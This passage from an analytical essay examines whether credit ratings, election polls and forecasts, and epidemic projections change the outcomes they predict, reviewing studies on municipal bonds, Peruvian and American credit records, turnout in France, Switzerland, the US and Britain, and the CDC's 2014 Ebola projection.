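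Moody's was also responsible for the largest experiment of this kind. For decades it had rated American towns, counties and school districts on a separate scale, based on how likely they were to need a rescue from a higher level of government. Its global scale, for companies and countries, measured expected losses. In April and May 2010, Moody's moved the municipal ratings onto the global scale. Ratings on more than $2.2 trillion of bonds rose by zero to three notches, and Moody's said the change did not reflect any improvement in the borrowers.

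*The Economic Effects of Public Financing* (Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira, 2015) compared municipalities that Moody's upgraded with those whose ratings already matched the global scale. Ratings rose by about half a notch more in the upgraded municipalities than in the others. S&P had only one scale, and its ratings of the two groups did not diverge, which supports the view that the upgraded municipalities had not become safer.

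| Outcome | Difference between upgraded municipalities and the others |
|---|---|
| Yield on new bonds | about 0.4 percentage points lower |
| Value of new bonds, three years after compared with three years before | about 22% higher |
| Local government jobs, year of the change | about 6% more growth |
| Private jobs, year of the change | about 3% more growth |
| Total income, year of the change | about 10% more growth |

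The lower yield would save about $18,000 a year on an average bond issue of $4.5 million. The effect on yields and borrowing is plausible because many investors in this market have little information besides ratings.

The figures for jobs and income are harder to accept. The average county in the data had about 4,500 local government employees and 66,000 private ones, so the percentages correspond to roughly 270 extra public jobs and 2,000 extra private ones. Seven private jobs for every public one is a lot, even though local governments can also spend borrowed money on construction and grants. The private job counts also refer to the week of 12 March, so the 2010 count came before the upgrades, and only a rise that shows up by March 2011 can be their effect. However, the gains were in shops, restaurants, health and education, which depend on local spending, and there were none in manufacturing,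 which supports the result.

If investors were merely fixated on the letters and would have paid more for an AA bond whatever AA meant, the rating still changed what borrowers paid, though the effect might fade as investors learned what the letters meant. A more serious objection is that the new scale also gave investors better information. It let them compare a town's bonds directly with a company's, and some may have discovered that towns were safer than they had thought. In that case, part of the fall in yields came from better knowledge of an unchanged risk, and the whole fall overstates the influence of the rating alone. Adelino and colleagues cite earlier work by Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen, which attributed the fall partly to better information and partly to lower regulatory costs for banks, insurers and pension funds.

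Rating agencies seldom rate a company above the government of its home country, a practice known as the *sovereign ceiling*. When an agency downgrades the government, it usually downgrades companies at the ceiling too, but it need not downgrade those rated slightly lower. *The Real Effects of Credit Ratings* (Almeida, Cunha, Ferreira and Restrepo, 2017) used this difference to study the effects of downgrades on companies. After a government's downgrade, companies at the ceiling faced higher borrowing costs, borrowed less and cut their investment by more than similar companies below it. A country's top-rated companies should normally be the ones best able to cope with a crisis, so weaker finances are an unlikely explanation. But these companies may have had closer ties to the government, and so more to lose from its troubles.

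None of these studies measured default. Cheaper borrowing should make default less likely, but the upgraded municipalities also took on more debt, which should make it more likely. A company that cuts investment has more cash this year and perhaps less in five years. Researchers have turned to consumers for evidence on default, because consumers default often enough for the rate to be measured.

### A bad rating from a currency movement in Peru

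In Peru, every bank must grade each of its customers from 0 (normal) to 4 (loss) and report the grade to a public register. If banks grade a customer differently, they must all adopt the worst grade given by any bank that holds at least 20% of the customer's debt. Many Peruvians borrow in both soles and US dollars. Garmaise and Natividad (2017), in *Consumer Default, Credit Reporting, and Borrowing Constraints*, saw that a change in the exchange rate could therefore trigger a downgrade by raising a harsher bank's share of the debt to 20%.

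A customer might have 19% of her debt in a badly rated dollar loan and 81% in a well-rated sol loan from another bank. If the dollar rises by about 7%, the dollar loan passes 20% of the total, and the other bank has to downgrade her as well. A customer whose badly rated loan is in soles and whose well-rated loan is in dollars keeps her good grade, though she has behaved no differently. Garmaise and Natividad compared borrowers just above and just below the 20% line between 2001 and 2011, and found that the two groups were alike in debt, past delinquency and other respects.

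| Time since the currency movement | Total loans of those still borrowing | Chance of leaving the loan market | Chance of having a loan in court collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | no change | no change | +1.2 points (not significant) |
| Two years | −32% | +2.1 points | +2.2 points (not significant) |
| Three years | −37% | +3.7 points | +2.7 points (borderline) |

Court collection follows serious delinquency, so the last column is the closest to default. On average, 13% of the borrowers studied had a loan in court collection, so an increase of 2.7 percentage points is a rise of about a fifth. But the 95% interval runs from about zero to 5.4 points.

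The downgrade, which Garmaise and Natividad describe as a wake-up call, also led some borrowers to pay off their worst debts. Among those who already had a loan in court collection, the ones above the line were 12.4 percentage points more likely to pay off at least one such loan within a year. But these borrowers' other loans were more likely to go bad, by 5.5 points after one year and 10 points after three. The bad grade was therefore partly self-defeating and partly self-fulfilling, and the self-fulfilling effect seems to have been larger by the third year.

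There are reasons to doubt the exact sizes of these effects. Borrowers repay old loans and take out new ones, so in the main estimate the currency movement raised the chance that a loan really exceeded 20% by only 12.7 percentage points. The table averages over everyone near the line, so the effect on the minority who crossed it must be several times larger. Dividing 2.7 by 0.127 gives about 21 points, which is very large for a downgrade that averaged less than one grade and was no longer statistically detectable after five months. Other versions of the calculation put the 12.7 points as high as 35, which would reduce the 21 to about 8 if nothing else changed. The main estimates also fit a very flexible curve on each side of the line, which can exaggerate a jump.

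The delay is also odd, because lending fell only after the downgrade itself had ended. Garmaise and Natividad infer that banks were reacting to the downgrade in the customer's credit history, since the rule requiring them to set aside more money for poorly graded loans no longer applied by then. The banks could have worked out that the downgrade resulted from a chance movement in the exchange rate, but apparently they didn't, or didn't think it was worth the effort.

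Garmaise and Natividad also asked how much of the damage after a real default comes from the record of it. Among people whom every lender had downgraded to the lowest grade, they compared those who got there through their own troubles with those whom the 20% rule had pushed there. They estimate that the rating alone accounts for 57% of the fall in borrowing after one year, 25% after two and 65% after three. The jumps from year to year suggest that these figures are imprecise.

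### Five points on an American credit score

The clearest evidence on default comes from *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores* (Duarte and Fonseca, July 2026). When an American applies for a loan, the lender's inquiry goes on the applicant's credit report and can lower the score. One scoring rule counts several inquiries within 14 days as one, so two people with almost identical reports and the same number of applications can have different scores if one person's inquiries fall just inside the limit and the other's just outside it. Duarte and Fonseca compared people on either side of the limit and found that an additional counted inquiry lowered the score by five points on average.

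The lower score made no difference to default among people with clean records, but it raised default over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points among people whose records already contained serious problems, such as missed debt payments. Duarte and Fonseca conclude that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default in the latter group is self-fulfilling.

A 3.2 percentage point rise in default is large for a five-point cut in the score. At the same rate, a 50-point cut would raise default by 32 percentage points, which is hard to believe as a general rule. More likely, some lenders have strict cutoffs, so five points make no difference to most people but matter a great deal to the few who lose a loan they were relying on. That would also explain the difference between the two groups, since people with clean records can usually borrow elsewhere.

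Duarte and Fonseca also find that a company that wants accurate forecasts would try to limit the defaults its scores cause, but one that wants to separate defaulters from non-defaulters would not. Suppose a forecaster correctly puts a borrower's risk at 10%. The expected squared error is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If a lower score pushes the risk up to 20%, even a correct forecast has an expected squared error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Causing defaults therefore makes the forecasts less accurate, at least while the risk stays below one half. Separation depends only on whether defaulters have lower scores than other people. A default caused by a low score adds another low-scoring defaulter, which makes the score appear better at separating the two groups.

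### Is a 76% fall in default credible?

Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth report a far larger effect in *Can Credit Rating Affect Credit Risk?*, which Public Citizen covered in *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate even if underlying record hasn't changed*. They studied borrowers on an online lending marketplace, using a March 2020 regulatory change that gave people with similar risk different scores. A FICO score (the most widely used American credit score) one standard deviation higher reduced the default rate over the following year by 76%, which would lower a 10% default rate to 2.4%.

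This number is hard to reconcile with the idea that scores also contain information. If the raw default rate fell by 76% with each standard deviation, the score's influence would explain the whole pattern, and lenders would learn nothing from a person's borrowing history. For influence to explain only half of the pattern, in proportional terms, the raw default rate would have to fall by 94% with each standard deviation. A borrower two standard deviations above another would then be about 300 times less likely to default, a much larger difference than actual credit scores show.

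March 2020 was also a poor month for such a test because the CARES Act, the American pandemic relief law passed that month, let many people suspend payments on mortgages and student loans. The Federal Reserve (2021) found that this probably made recent payment history a less reliable sign of risk, and that many borrowers moved out of the lowest score group without necessarily becoming safer. People who can skip a mortgage payment have more cash to repay an online loan. If the borrowers whose scores rose in Purnanandam and Wirth's data were also more likely to get this relief, the relief caused some of the fall in default.

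The effect plausibly runs in this direction, and Duarte and Fonseca found the same for people with damaged records. But 76% is best treated as an upper extreme until someone finds a similar figure in an ordinary year.

Changing a credit report does not always affect the borrower. In April 2023 the three big American credit bureaus stopped reporting medical debts below $500. *The Effects of Deleting Medical Debt from Consumer Credit Reports* compared people whose medical debts were just above and just below that amount and found no direct benefit from the deletion, with estimates precise enough to rule out even small changes in access to credit. The small debts had hardly helped to predict default, so lenders had little reason to change their decisions when the debts disappeared from the reports.

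### Can a downgrade push a country into default?

A country's downgrade could start a spiral in which investors demand more interest, the extra interest strains the budget, and the strain justifies another downgrade. Ferri, Liu and Stiglitz made this charge in 1999, arguing that the agencies had failed to foresee the Asian financial crisis and then tried to restore their reputations by downgrading Thailand, Malaysia and Indonesia too harshly. Later work disputed this. Mora found that ratings had been slow to change, and El-Shagi noted that many downgrades came near the end of the crisis or after it, which suggests that the agencies were following the market.

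The euro crisis revived the argument. Gärtner and Griesbach (2012) estimated one curve for the interest rate that investors demand at each rating and another for the rating that agencies give at each interest rate. Where the curves cross, the rating and the interest rate are consistent with each other. They found that the curves could cross twice, once at a stable equilibrium with a high rating and a low interest rate, and once at an unstable equilibrium with a lower rating. If a country's rating falls below the unstable equilibrium, each downgrade raises the interest rate enough to justify the next, until the country defaults or someone rescues it.

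El-Shagi and von Schweinitz (2016), in *The joint dynamics of sovereign ratings and government bond yields*, looked for the same pattern in monthly data on 46 countries from 1980 to 2014. They found only one crossing, the good one. Ratings and yields moved slowly back towards it after a shock, and the usual risk premium was not high enough at any rating to justify a further downgrade. One downgrade slightly raised the chance of another in the short run, and a fall to B or below, well short of investment grade, raised interest rates sharply and for years. In their simulations of past episodes, however, downgrades were very unlikely to have caused the most extreme jumps in yields. Yields tended to peak at about the time of a downgrade and then fall, which is hard to reconcile with downgrades setting off a spiral.

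A spiral in government debt also starts slowly, because a higher yield applies only to new borrowing. Suppose a country owes as much as it produces in a year and has to replace a tenth of that debt annually. If a downgrade adds three percentage points to its yield, the extra interest comes to 0.3% of national income in the first year and 0.6% in the second. The high rate has to last for years before it does serious harm. The harm comes much sooner if most of the debt is short-term, but such countries usually have poor ratings already.

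The two studies disagree mainly about the effect of ratings at the bottom of the scale, where there is little data. Nearly 60% of El-Shagi and von Schweinitz's observations have a rating in the top two bands, and only 3.5% include any change of rating. Gärtner and Griesbach dealt with the shortage by assuming a mathematical shape for the effect of ratings, with linear, exponential and cubic versions. An exponential or cubic curve can bend steeply at the low end because of how it fits the rest of the data, and a steep bend produces a second crossing. El-Shagi and von Schweinitz let the effect vary freely from grade to grade, but penalised large differences between neighbouring grades. The penalty reduces the risk of a false finding based on a handful of bad months in one country, but it could also hide a real jump in the effect.

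They also used their data to answer different questions. El-Shagi and von Schweinitz estimated a single pair of curves for 46 countries over 34 years. Most of those countries could print the currency they borrowed in, but euro members could not, and a spiral that threatened only euro members might not show up in the average. But a few years of crisis in a few countries are a weak basis for a general threshold, especially when the most extreme figures come from Greece. In El-Shagi and von Schweinitz's data, Greece is the only country whose yield exceeded 20% after inflation, apart from one outlier they excluded.

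On balance, the evidence is against a spiral for countries with middling or good ratings, but El-Shagi and von Schweinitz cannot rule one out for countries with the very worst ratings. A spiral of falling confidence could also happen without the agencies. El-Shagi and von Schweinitz cite work by De Vries and De Haan showing that after the summer of 2012, when the European Central Bank pledged to do whatever it took to save the euro, yields in the weaker euro countries fell quickly as investors regained confidence, while the countries' ratings stayed very low.

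## Do polls and election forecasts change who votes and who wins?

Polls and forecasts can change an election result only if they influence many people and help one side more than the other. One voter's response to a poll almost never changes an election, unlike one lender's response to a credit rating, which can change a borrower's fortunes. Polls and forecasts can affect who turns out, whom people vote for, and what campaigns, donors and officials do before election day.

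### Turnout when voters already know the result

Until 2005, some French citizens voted for a president after hearing who had won. French television announces very accurate estimates of the result at 8 p.m. on election day, when the last mainland polling stations close. People were still voting at that time in the Caribbean territories, where it was early afternoon, and in French Polynesia, where it was morning. These late voters could rarely have changed the outcome, because the territories west of the mainland have only about 1.5% of the electorate. A 2005 reform moved their vote to Saturday, the day before the mainland's.

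*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares turnout in the five western territories with turnout in four eastern ones, where voters had no exit poll information before or after the reform.

| Average turnout in presidential elections | 2002 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western territories | 46% | 65% | +19 points |
| Eastern territories | 55% | 64% | +9 points |

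On these rounded figures, turnout rose about ten points more in the western territories, and Morton and colleagues estimate that knowing the result had lowered turnout there by 11 points. Adding the mainland to the calculation or allowing for different trends over time gives estimates between 6 and 18 points.

The reform also changed the day of the week on which people voted, which could have affected turnout by itself. Parliamentary elections provide a check, because the mainland's results don't decide who will represent an overseas district. Turnout in those elections rose by an estimated 4 points more in the west than in the east. The standard error is 5 points, so the difference could easily be chance, but it also isn't clearly different from 11 points. Knowing the result very probably kept people at home, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

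A later French case gives a smaller figure. French media are not allowed to publish exit polls while people are voting, but Belgian and Swiss media do, and many French readers visit their websites. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* examines the second round of that year's presidential election, when these outlets released their figures with unusual timing and confidence. Turnout fell by 3 to 4 percentage points after the release, and the fall was initially larger near the Belgian border. But turnout had followed a similar pattern in earlier elections, so the exit polls may explain only part of the drop.

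A formula from 1968 by the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook helps to explain why a known result should have more effect than a poll. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, in *Projecting Confidence*, use it in their study of election forecasts. A person votes if

P × B + D > C,

where P is the perceived chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if the preferred candidate wins, D is the sense of duty, and C is the cost in time and trouble. Once the result is certain, P is zero, and only people whose sense of duty outweighs the cost still vote. A poll leaves P above zero, because polls can be wrong and voters can change their minds. Most people have also seen other polls, so one more changes P only a little. The French figure of 11 points is therefore better read as a rough ceiling on what a poll could do by making a contest look settled.

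### Close polls and higher turnout

In Switzerland, the last national poll before a referendum usually comes out 11 days before voting day, when postal votes are already arriving. The canton of Geneva records how many it receives each day. *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2023) used these records for 52 voting days to test whether more people voted after a close poll.

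Closeness here is the losing side's share in the poll, which averaged 38%. In a poll one standard deviation closer, that share was about 46%, which cuts the gap between the sides from 23 points to 8. After such a poll, turnout was about 0.4 points higher on each of the next three days, or 1.2 points in all. Turnout had not differed before the poll's release, so the importance of the issue is unlikely to explain the rise. Campaigns placed more newspaper advertisements after close polls, but only three days later, when turnout had already risen.

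It is less certain that all of these were extra votes rather than earlier ones, because the total effect up to voting day was statistically significant only at the 10% level. Evidence from the rest of the country makes a real effect more likely. Close polls were associated with higher turnout in cantons whose newspapers covered the polls more. In places whose own votes were a poor guide to how close the national contest was, turnout followed that closeness only after national polling began in 1998.

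American field experiments have given mixed results. Westwood and colleagues cite one in which telling people by telephone that a race was close made them more likely to vote, while postcards with the same message had no detectable effect. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2017) reports two large experiments that found no effect on turnout. In the first, the researchers surveyed voters in 13 states before the 2010 elections for governor. They showed some people the closest recent poll, where the lead averaged 2.3 points, and others the least close, where it averaged 16.3. They later checked official records to see who had voted.

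People changed their beliefs, but by much less than the polls differed. Those who saw the close poll expected a winning margin 2.8 points smaller than the others did. They also rated the chance that fewer than 100 votes would decide the election about 2.5 points higher. Most voters had greatly overestimated that chance to begin with. The median answer was 10%, although only one of 835 contested elections for governor since 1950 had been that close. The changes in belief had no detectable effect on turnout.

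The 2010 experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect, so Gerber and colleagues ran a larger one in 2014. They sent postcards with poll results to households with about 125,000 voters in seven states. People who received a close poll were 0.29 percentage points more likely to vote than people who received a less close one, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment rules out an effect of more than about 0.8 points.

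Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that such experiments may find no effect because both groups see other polls before they vote. Gerber and colleagues had foreseen this problem, so in 2010 they showed people the poll and immediately asked how likely they were to vote. The two groups' answers did not differ.

The Swiss result and these two American ones conflict less than they seem to. In Geneva, narrowing the gap by 15 points raised turnout by 1.2 points, or about 0.08 points for each point of the gap. The leads on the 2014 postcards averaged 0.3 and 7.7 points, a difference of 7.4. At the Geneva rate, that would change turnout by about 0.6 points, an effect too small to rule out from the American experiment's results. Both the Swiss and American results are consistent with turnout changing by less than one point for the differences normally found between polls.

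In British general elections, people vote for a local member of parliament, while most polls describe the national race. Alabrese and Fetzer (2024), in *Opinion Polls, Turnout and the Demand for Safe Seats*, studied the nine elections from 1983 to 2017. When national polls showed one party far ahead, turnout was lower, especially in safe seats and when the polls came close to election day. The study is better at showing where polls matter most than how much they matter overall, because it compares constituencies within each election, and all of them see the same national polls.

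### Which side stays at home?

Lower turnout changes the result only if one side loses more voters than the other. A big lead in the polls could make the leader's supporters complacent or discourage the other side, and the evidence is mixed.

In Switzerland, close polls raised turnout most in municipalities that leaned towards the trailing side, and that side's vote share rose there too. Bursztyn and colleagues call this an underdog effect. But it also means that a lopsided poll hurts the trailing side, because fewer of its supporters vote. The feedback is therefore positive, since doing better in the poll helps a side do better in the vote.

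In Britain, Alabrese and Fetzer find a pattern closer to complacency. A large lead in the national polls helps the leading party's local opponent, whether that is the runner-up in a seat the leading party holds or the incumbent in a seat held by the other main party. The effect is strongest in safe seats, where it is least likely to change who wins.

Studies of other countries are inconclusive. Bursztyn and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment and a field experiment in South Africa that both found a bandwagon effect, in which people were more likely to vote when their side was ahead. Surveys of American voters have given results in both directions.

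### An 84% chance or a four-point lead?

Since 2008, websites such as FiveThirtyEight have made it common to present a race as a probability of winning, which can make a small lead look like a large one. The statistician Andrew Gelman gives the example of a candidate polling at 52% with a standard error of two points. Newspapers used to call this a statistical tie, but it implies an 84% chance of winning.

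Westwood and colleagues gave 4,151 Americans a forecast for an invented Senate race. Some saw the expected vote share, some the chance of winning, and some both. The table shows the average answers of people who saw only one figure, for the largest lead in the experiment.

| Forecast shown | Vote share people expected | Chance of winning people gave |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
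| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected something close to a landslide. Nearly one in ten of them estimated the candidate's vote share to be within a point of the probability they had just read, so some had probably confused the two. The two forecasts weren't quite equivalent, although the researchers treated them as if they were. Half of the people who saw a vote share without a probability were also shown a margin of error of two points, and with that margin, a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote is almost certain to win. The people who read about vote shares therefore underestimated the leader's chances even more than the table suggests.

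About 93% of people in every group said they would vote. People can say this without following through, so Westwood and colleagues designed a game in which voting cost money. They gave each of 1,171 players $15 and assigned them to one of two teams for each of five rounds. Players saw a forecast of their team's vote share and its chance of winning, and then chose whether to pay $1 to vote. They gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. Winning instead of losing was therefore worth $4, so a vote was worth $1 only if it had more than a 25% chance of deciding the round.

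Players saw random forecasts. They were 3.4 percentage points less likely to vote when the stated chance of winning was 20 points away from even than when it was even, and 6.9 points less likely when it was 40 points away. The stated vote share had no detectable effect, but this doesn't rule one out, because the shares ranged only from 40% to 60% and the estimate was imprecise. Per percentage point, the estimated effect of vote share was about as large as that of the chance of winning.

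In the Twitter dispute that followed the experiment, Nate Silver, the founder of FiveThirtyEight, objected that its results contradicted its own theory, since people who saw a probability were underconfident. They did underestimate the candidate's chances, answering 70% after reading 87%. But they also greatly overestimated the candidate's vote share, and they may decide whether to vote based on how close the race looks.

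Another critic, Oleg Urminsky, had found with Lucy Shen that probability forecasts led to more extreme beliefs about who would win, but had no significant effect on whether people said they would vote. Urminsky also pointed out that the misunderstanding is small in close races and large only when one side is far ahead, when a great many people would have to stay home to change the result.

Gelman agreed with Westwood and colleagues about how people read probabilities and rejected Silver's objection. He also thought that Urminsky and Shen's first study, with about 200 people, was too small to rule out an effect on voting. But he doubted the larger claim that such forecasts can swing elections. Because so many things influence whether people vote, he was sceptical that the way a forecast is presented has a large effect, though even a small effect might swing a close election. The reply to Urminsky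 was that a survey can hardly detect a fall in voting when 93% of people say they will vote, which is why the game put a price on voting.

The game is good evidence that a lopsided probability can discourage people from taking a small action that costs money, but it is weak evidence about real elections, where duty, habit and friends also matter and the stakes are much higher than $4.

### Do voters switch to the winner?

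Forecasts can also change which candidate people choose, through a bandwagon or underdog effect or through tactical voting. Tactical voters give up a preferred candidate who has little chance of winning and support the more acceptable of the leading candidates. Gerber and colleagues describe a 1994 experiment with about 400 voters in which close polls affected which candidate people preferred but not turnout.

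Morton and colleagues also looked for a bandwagon effect in the French overseas territories. Before the reform, candidates with larger leads on the mainland also had larger leads in the western territories, but after it the relationship reversed. They conclude that voters who knew the result had favoured the winner. But the calculation uses only 60 observations (five territories in 12 rounds of voting), and only four rounds came after the reform. A few candidates who happened to be popular or unpopular overseas could have produced the same pattern.

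In California's 2008 presidential primary, some small precincts had to vote by post. One study found that candidates who had already withdrawn did better in those precincts, presumably because many people had voted before hearing the news. Barack Obama, who was ahead at the time, did worse there. This suggests that late information moved some voters towards Obama, although part of the difference could be due to tactical voting by people whose favourites had left the race.

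Brazil's 2018 presidential election seems to be the most dramatic example. New fingerprint readers caused long queues, and some people were still waiting to vote at 7 p.m. Brasília time, when officials began publishing results that showed Jair Bolsonaro well ahead. Researchers compared the voting machines still in use then with the others, adjusting for length of delay, age, education and other differences.

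| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Machines still in use after 7 p.m. | 8,548 | about 1,000 |
| Difference in Bolsonaro's share | +5.7 points | +11.8 points |
| Difference in Fernando Haddad's share | −7.4 points | −12.1 points |

The second round had only two candidates, which rules out tactical voting. Blank and spoiled ballots hardly changed, so voters appear to have switched from Haddad to Bolsonaro. Waiting in a queue doesn't explain the pattern, since Bolsonaro did slightly worse on voting machines that closed late but before the results came out.

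Seeing the results could plausibly have moved some voters to Bolsonaro, but an effect of 11.8 points is implausibly large. Each machine's total combines all the votes of the day, and only the last voters in the queue could have seen the results. If a tenth of the votes on a machine came after 7 p.m., Bolsonaro's share could rise by only ten points even if all of those voters switched to him from Haddad. If half of the late voters already supported Bolsonaro and a quarter of the rest switched to him, about 94% of the day's votes would have to come after 7 p.m. to produce the 11.8-point difference. Most of the difference must therefore have another cause, possibly that the adjustment for delay did not work well for the machines with the longest queues.

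India votes in stages and forbids the reporting of early results until everyone has voted. Research there by Chatterjee and Kamal suggests that voters may move towards the underdog when a race is not competitive. The study of the 2017 French election could not rule out a small underdog effect, which would have cut Emmanuel Macron's margin by about one point in an election he won by 32 points.

These studies make it likely that some people change their vote when they learn who is winning, but they don't establish how many. They also provide little evidence about ordinary polls, which are less certain than official results and leave voters weeks to hear other views.

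### Campaigns, newspapers and officials

Campaigns and officials are few, so a forecast that changes one of their decisions can have a large effect without directly changing any voter's beliefs. Parties spend more money and contact more voters where they expect a close result, which Gerber and colleagues give as one reason turnout is higher in close elections. The extra advertisements in Geneva after close polls are a small example.

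Newspapers may also choose which polls to publish based on how they expect voters to react. Alabrese and Fetzer find that in the last week before British elections, Conservative-leaning newspapers published polls that put the Conservatives about 1.5 points lower than polls in other papers did. These papers may have wanted to frighten Conservative supporters into voting, or they may simply have hired polling companies whose methods gave the party lower figures.

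On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, an error in how FiveThirtyEight's live forecast interpreted early vote counts briefly put Republicans' chance of keeping the House of Representatives at 60%. Westwood and colleagues report that betting odds on a Republican victory rose above 50% at about the same time, and that yields on US government bonds rose briefly. Traders may have been reacting to the forecast or misreading the same early counts.

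Two decisions before the 2016 presidential election may have depended on the expectation that Hillary Clinton would win. According to press reports cited by Westwood and colleagues, confidence in a Clinton victory was one reason for the Obama administration's muted response to Russian interference. Shortly before the election, FBI director James Comey wrote to Congress about reopening the investigation into Clinton's emails, and he later said that his certainty that she would win had influenced the decision. Nobody can tell whether Comey would have acted differently if the forecasts had shown an even race, or how many votes Clinton lost because of the letter.

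### Did forecasts cost Clinton the presidency?

Forecasters in 2016 gave Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning. She lost Michigan by 0.2 percentage points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, and would have become president if she had won all three. She would have won Wisconsin with about 1.7% more voters there.

Westwood and colleagues argue that overconfidence may have kept some of those voters at home. More than 30% of Democrats in a national survey expected Clinton to win comfortably, and people who expect a comfortable win have been about 2.5 points less likely to vote. The audience for forecasting websites also leaned left, so forecasts probably reached more of Clinton's supporters than of Donald Trump's.

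A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that forecasts caused all of the Democrats' confidence, that the confidence caused all of the difference in turnout, and that Republicans were unaffected. Democratic turnout would have fallen by 0.75 points (30% of 2.5). If 70% of Democrats would otherwise have voted, Clinton would have lost about 1% of their votes, or about half a point of the margin. That would have been enough to change the result in Michigan, but not in Pennsylvania or Wisconsin.

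The effects in the voting game were several times larger, and would have been enough if they had applied fully to Clinton's supporters and not at all to Trump's. But in the game, players were less likely to vote when the forecast was lopsided, and the researchers found no sign that it mattered whether their own team was ahead or behind. If American voters behaved like the Swiss, forecasts of a Clinton victory would have hurt Trump more.

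Forecasts may therefore have caused Clinton's defeat by lowering turnout, but there is little evidence that they did. They could also have contributed by influencing Comey's decision to send his letter, which would require only one person to have acted on the expectation that Clinton would win. However, that expectation need not have come from a published forecast, and the letter's effect on the vote is uncertain.

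### When could a forecast reverse a result?

The table shows an invented election in which 52% of the electorate supports one candidate and 48% the other. Without a forecast, 60% of each side would vote.

| Fall in turnout among the leader's supporters | Fall among the other side | Leader's winning margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 4.0 points |
| 3 points | 3 points | 4.0 points |
| 3 points | 2 points | 3.1 points |
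| 3 points | None | 1.4 points |
| 5 points | None | −0.3 points |

If turnout falls equally on both sides, the margin doesn't change. To reverse a four-point lead, turnout would have to fall by nearly five points on the leading side alone. The largest possible shift in the margin is roughly the change in overall turnout divided by overall turnout. In a Swiss referendum with 45% turnout, a 1.2-point increase in turnout could shift the margin by up to about 2.7 points if every additional voter supported the same side.

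Most elections are not very close. The winning margins in French presidential run-offs from 1981 to 2012 ranged from 3.3 to 8 points, except in 2002, when the margin was 64 points. The average margin in Swiss referendums between 1981 and 2019 was around 30 points. Bursztyn and colleagues calculate that different polls could have reversed several important Swiss votes, on subjects including immigration, pensions and company taxes. This is credible for votes decided by a point or two, but only if the extra turnout came mainly from one side.

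The same figures put an upper limit on the average feedback strength. In Geneva, a 7.65-point rise in the trailing side's poll share could have raised its vote share by at most about 1.4 points, a feedback strength of less than 0.2. That is far below the 1 needed for two different polls to each be self-fulfilling.

Tactical voting could be strong enough to change who wins. Suppose 40% of voters support candidate A, 31% support B and 29% support C, and supporters of B and C would each accept the other to keep A out. If there is no poll and nobody switches, A wins. If a poll shows B ahead of C and half of C's supporters switch, B wins with 45.5%. If a poll mistakenly shows C ahead of B and half of B's supporters switch, C wins with 44.5%. An error of a point or two for each candidate is enough to produce that mistake, and is well within the normal error of a poll.

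## Did epidemic projections prevent the outbreaks they described?

An epidemic projection may change the outcome by swaying only a few ministers, who can close every school in a country, whereas a poll has to sway thousands of voters to change an election. Admirers of two famous projections, for Ebola in 2014 and Covid in 2020, say the projections helped prevent the disasters they described, while critics say the projections were simply wrong.

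### What a projection predicts

A forecast is what its author expects to happen, while a *conditional projection* describes what would happen under stated assumptions, such as no change in behaviour. If people do change their behaviour and the projected outcome doesn't occur, that doesn't make the projection wrong. Planners also use a "reasonable worst case", which they choose because it is bad enough to be worth preparing for. The Cabinet Office's *Reasonable worst-case planning scenario, 29 March 2020* (2020) comes with a warning not to read it as a forecast of the most likely course of events.

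When people act and the projected disaster does not happen, the projection has not failed. But the projection may not be why they acted, because people also react to the disease itself, whether or not anyone publishes a model.

Suppose researchers project 100,000 deaths if nobody changes their behaviour. Without the projection, people and officials would still act once they saw neighbours fall ill and hospitals fill up, and 30,000 would die. With it, they act sooner and 20,000 die. The projection has saved 10,000 lives, but comparing it with the outcome suggests 80,000. Researchers can count only the 20,000 deaths and have to estimate the 100,000 and the 30,000 with models.

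### The CDC's 1.4 million Ebola cases

By the end of August 2014, Liberia and Sierra Leone had 2,914 known or suspected Ebola cases. In *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic*, Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used a spreadsheet model to project how many more would follow. Their model divided patients into those in hospital, those elsewhere with precautions such as safe burial, and those at home with no effective isolation. In Liberia, more than 80% were in the last group. The researchers fitted the model to the cases so far and ran it forward assuming that neither medical care nor behaviour would change.

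Meltzer and colleagues projected 550,000 reported cases in the two countries by 20 January 2015. They also multiplied this by 2.5 to allow for unreported cases, which gave 1.4 million, or about one person in eight. They based the multiplier on a single day in August, when experts' estimates of hospital beds in use were about 2.5 times the number implied by the model.

| Date | Projected reported cases | Cases in World Health Organization counts |
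|---|---|---|
| End of September 2014 | 8,000 | about 6,300 |
| 20 January 2015 | 550,000 | about 18,800 |

The official counts also leave out unreported cases, so it is fair to compare them with the projection of 550,000, which was about 29 times too high. By the end of the epidemic, the two countries had counted about 25,000 cases.

Small changes in the growth rate greatly change the total over such a period. If 8,000 cases double every 20 days, they become about 390,000 in the 112 days from the end of September to 20 January, compared with about 106,000 if they double every 30 days. Cases in Liberia were doubling in less than 20 days, so the CDC's total was higher still. Meltzer and colleagues acknowledged that it might be better to project only about three months ahead.

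*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes an account that describes the 1.4 million figure as a "call to arms" that set off the international response. The dates don't fit this account well. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 8 August, and on 16 September President Obama announced that up to 3,000 American troops would go to West Africa and build treatment units. The CDC released its projection a week later. Meltzer and colleagues mentioned the new commitments and said that the highest figures would become "very unlikely" once governments carried them out.

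Newspapers paid less attention to that qualification. *CDC Statements On MMWR Ebola Estimates* (2014) noted that headlines led with the large number and the caveats came much further down. Officials may also have seen the figures before their release, and the figures may have helped sustain funding. The US Congress approved $5.4 billion for the Ebola response in December, but no one can observe what it would have approved without the projection.

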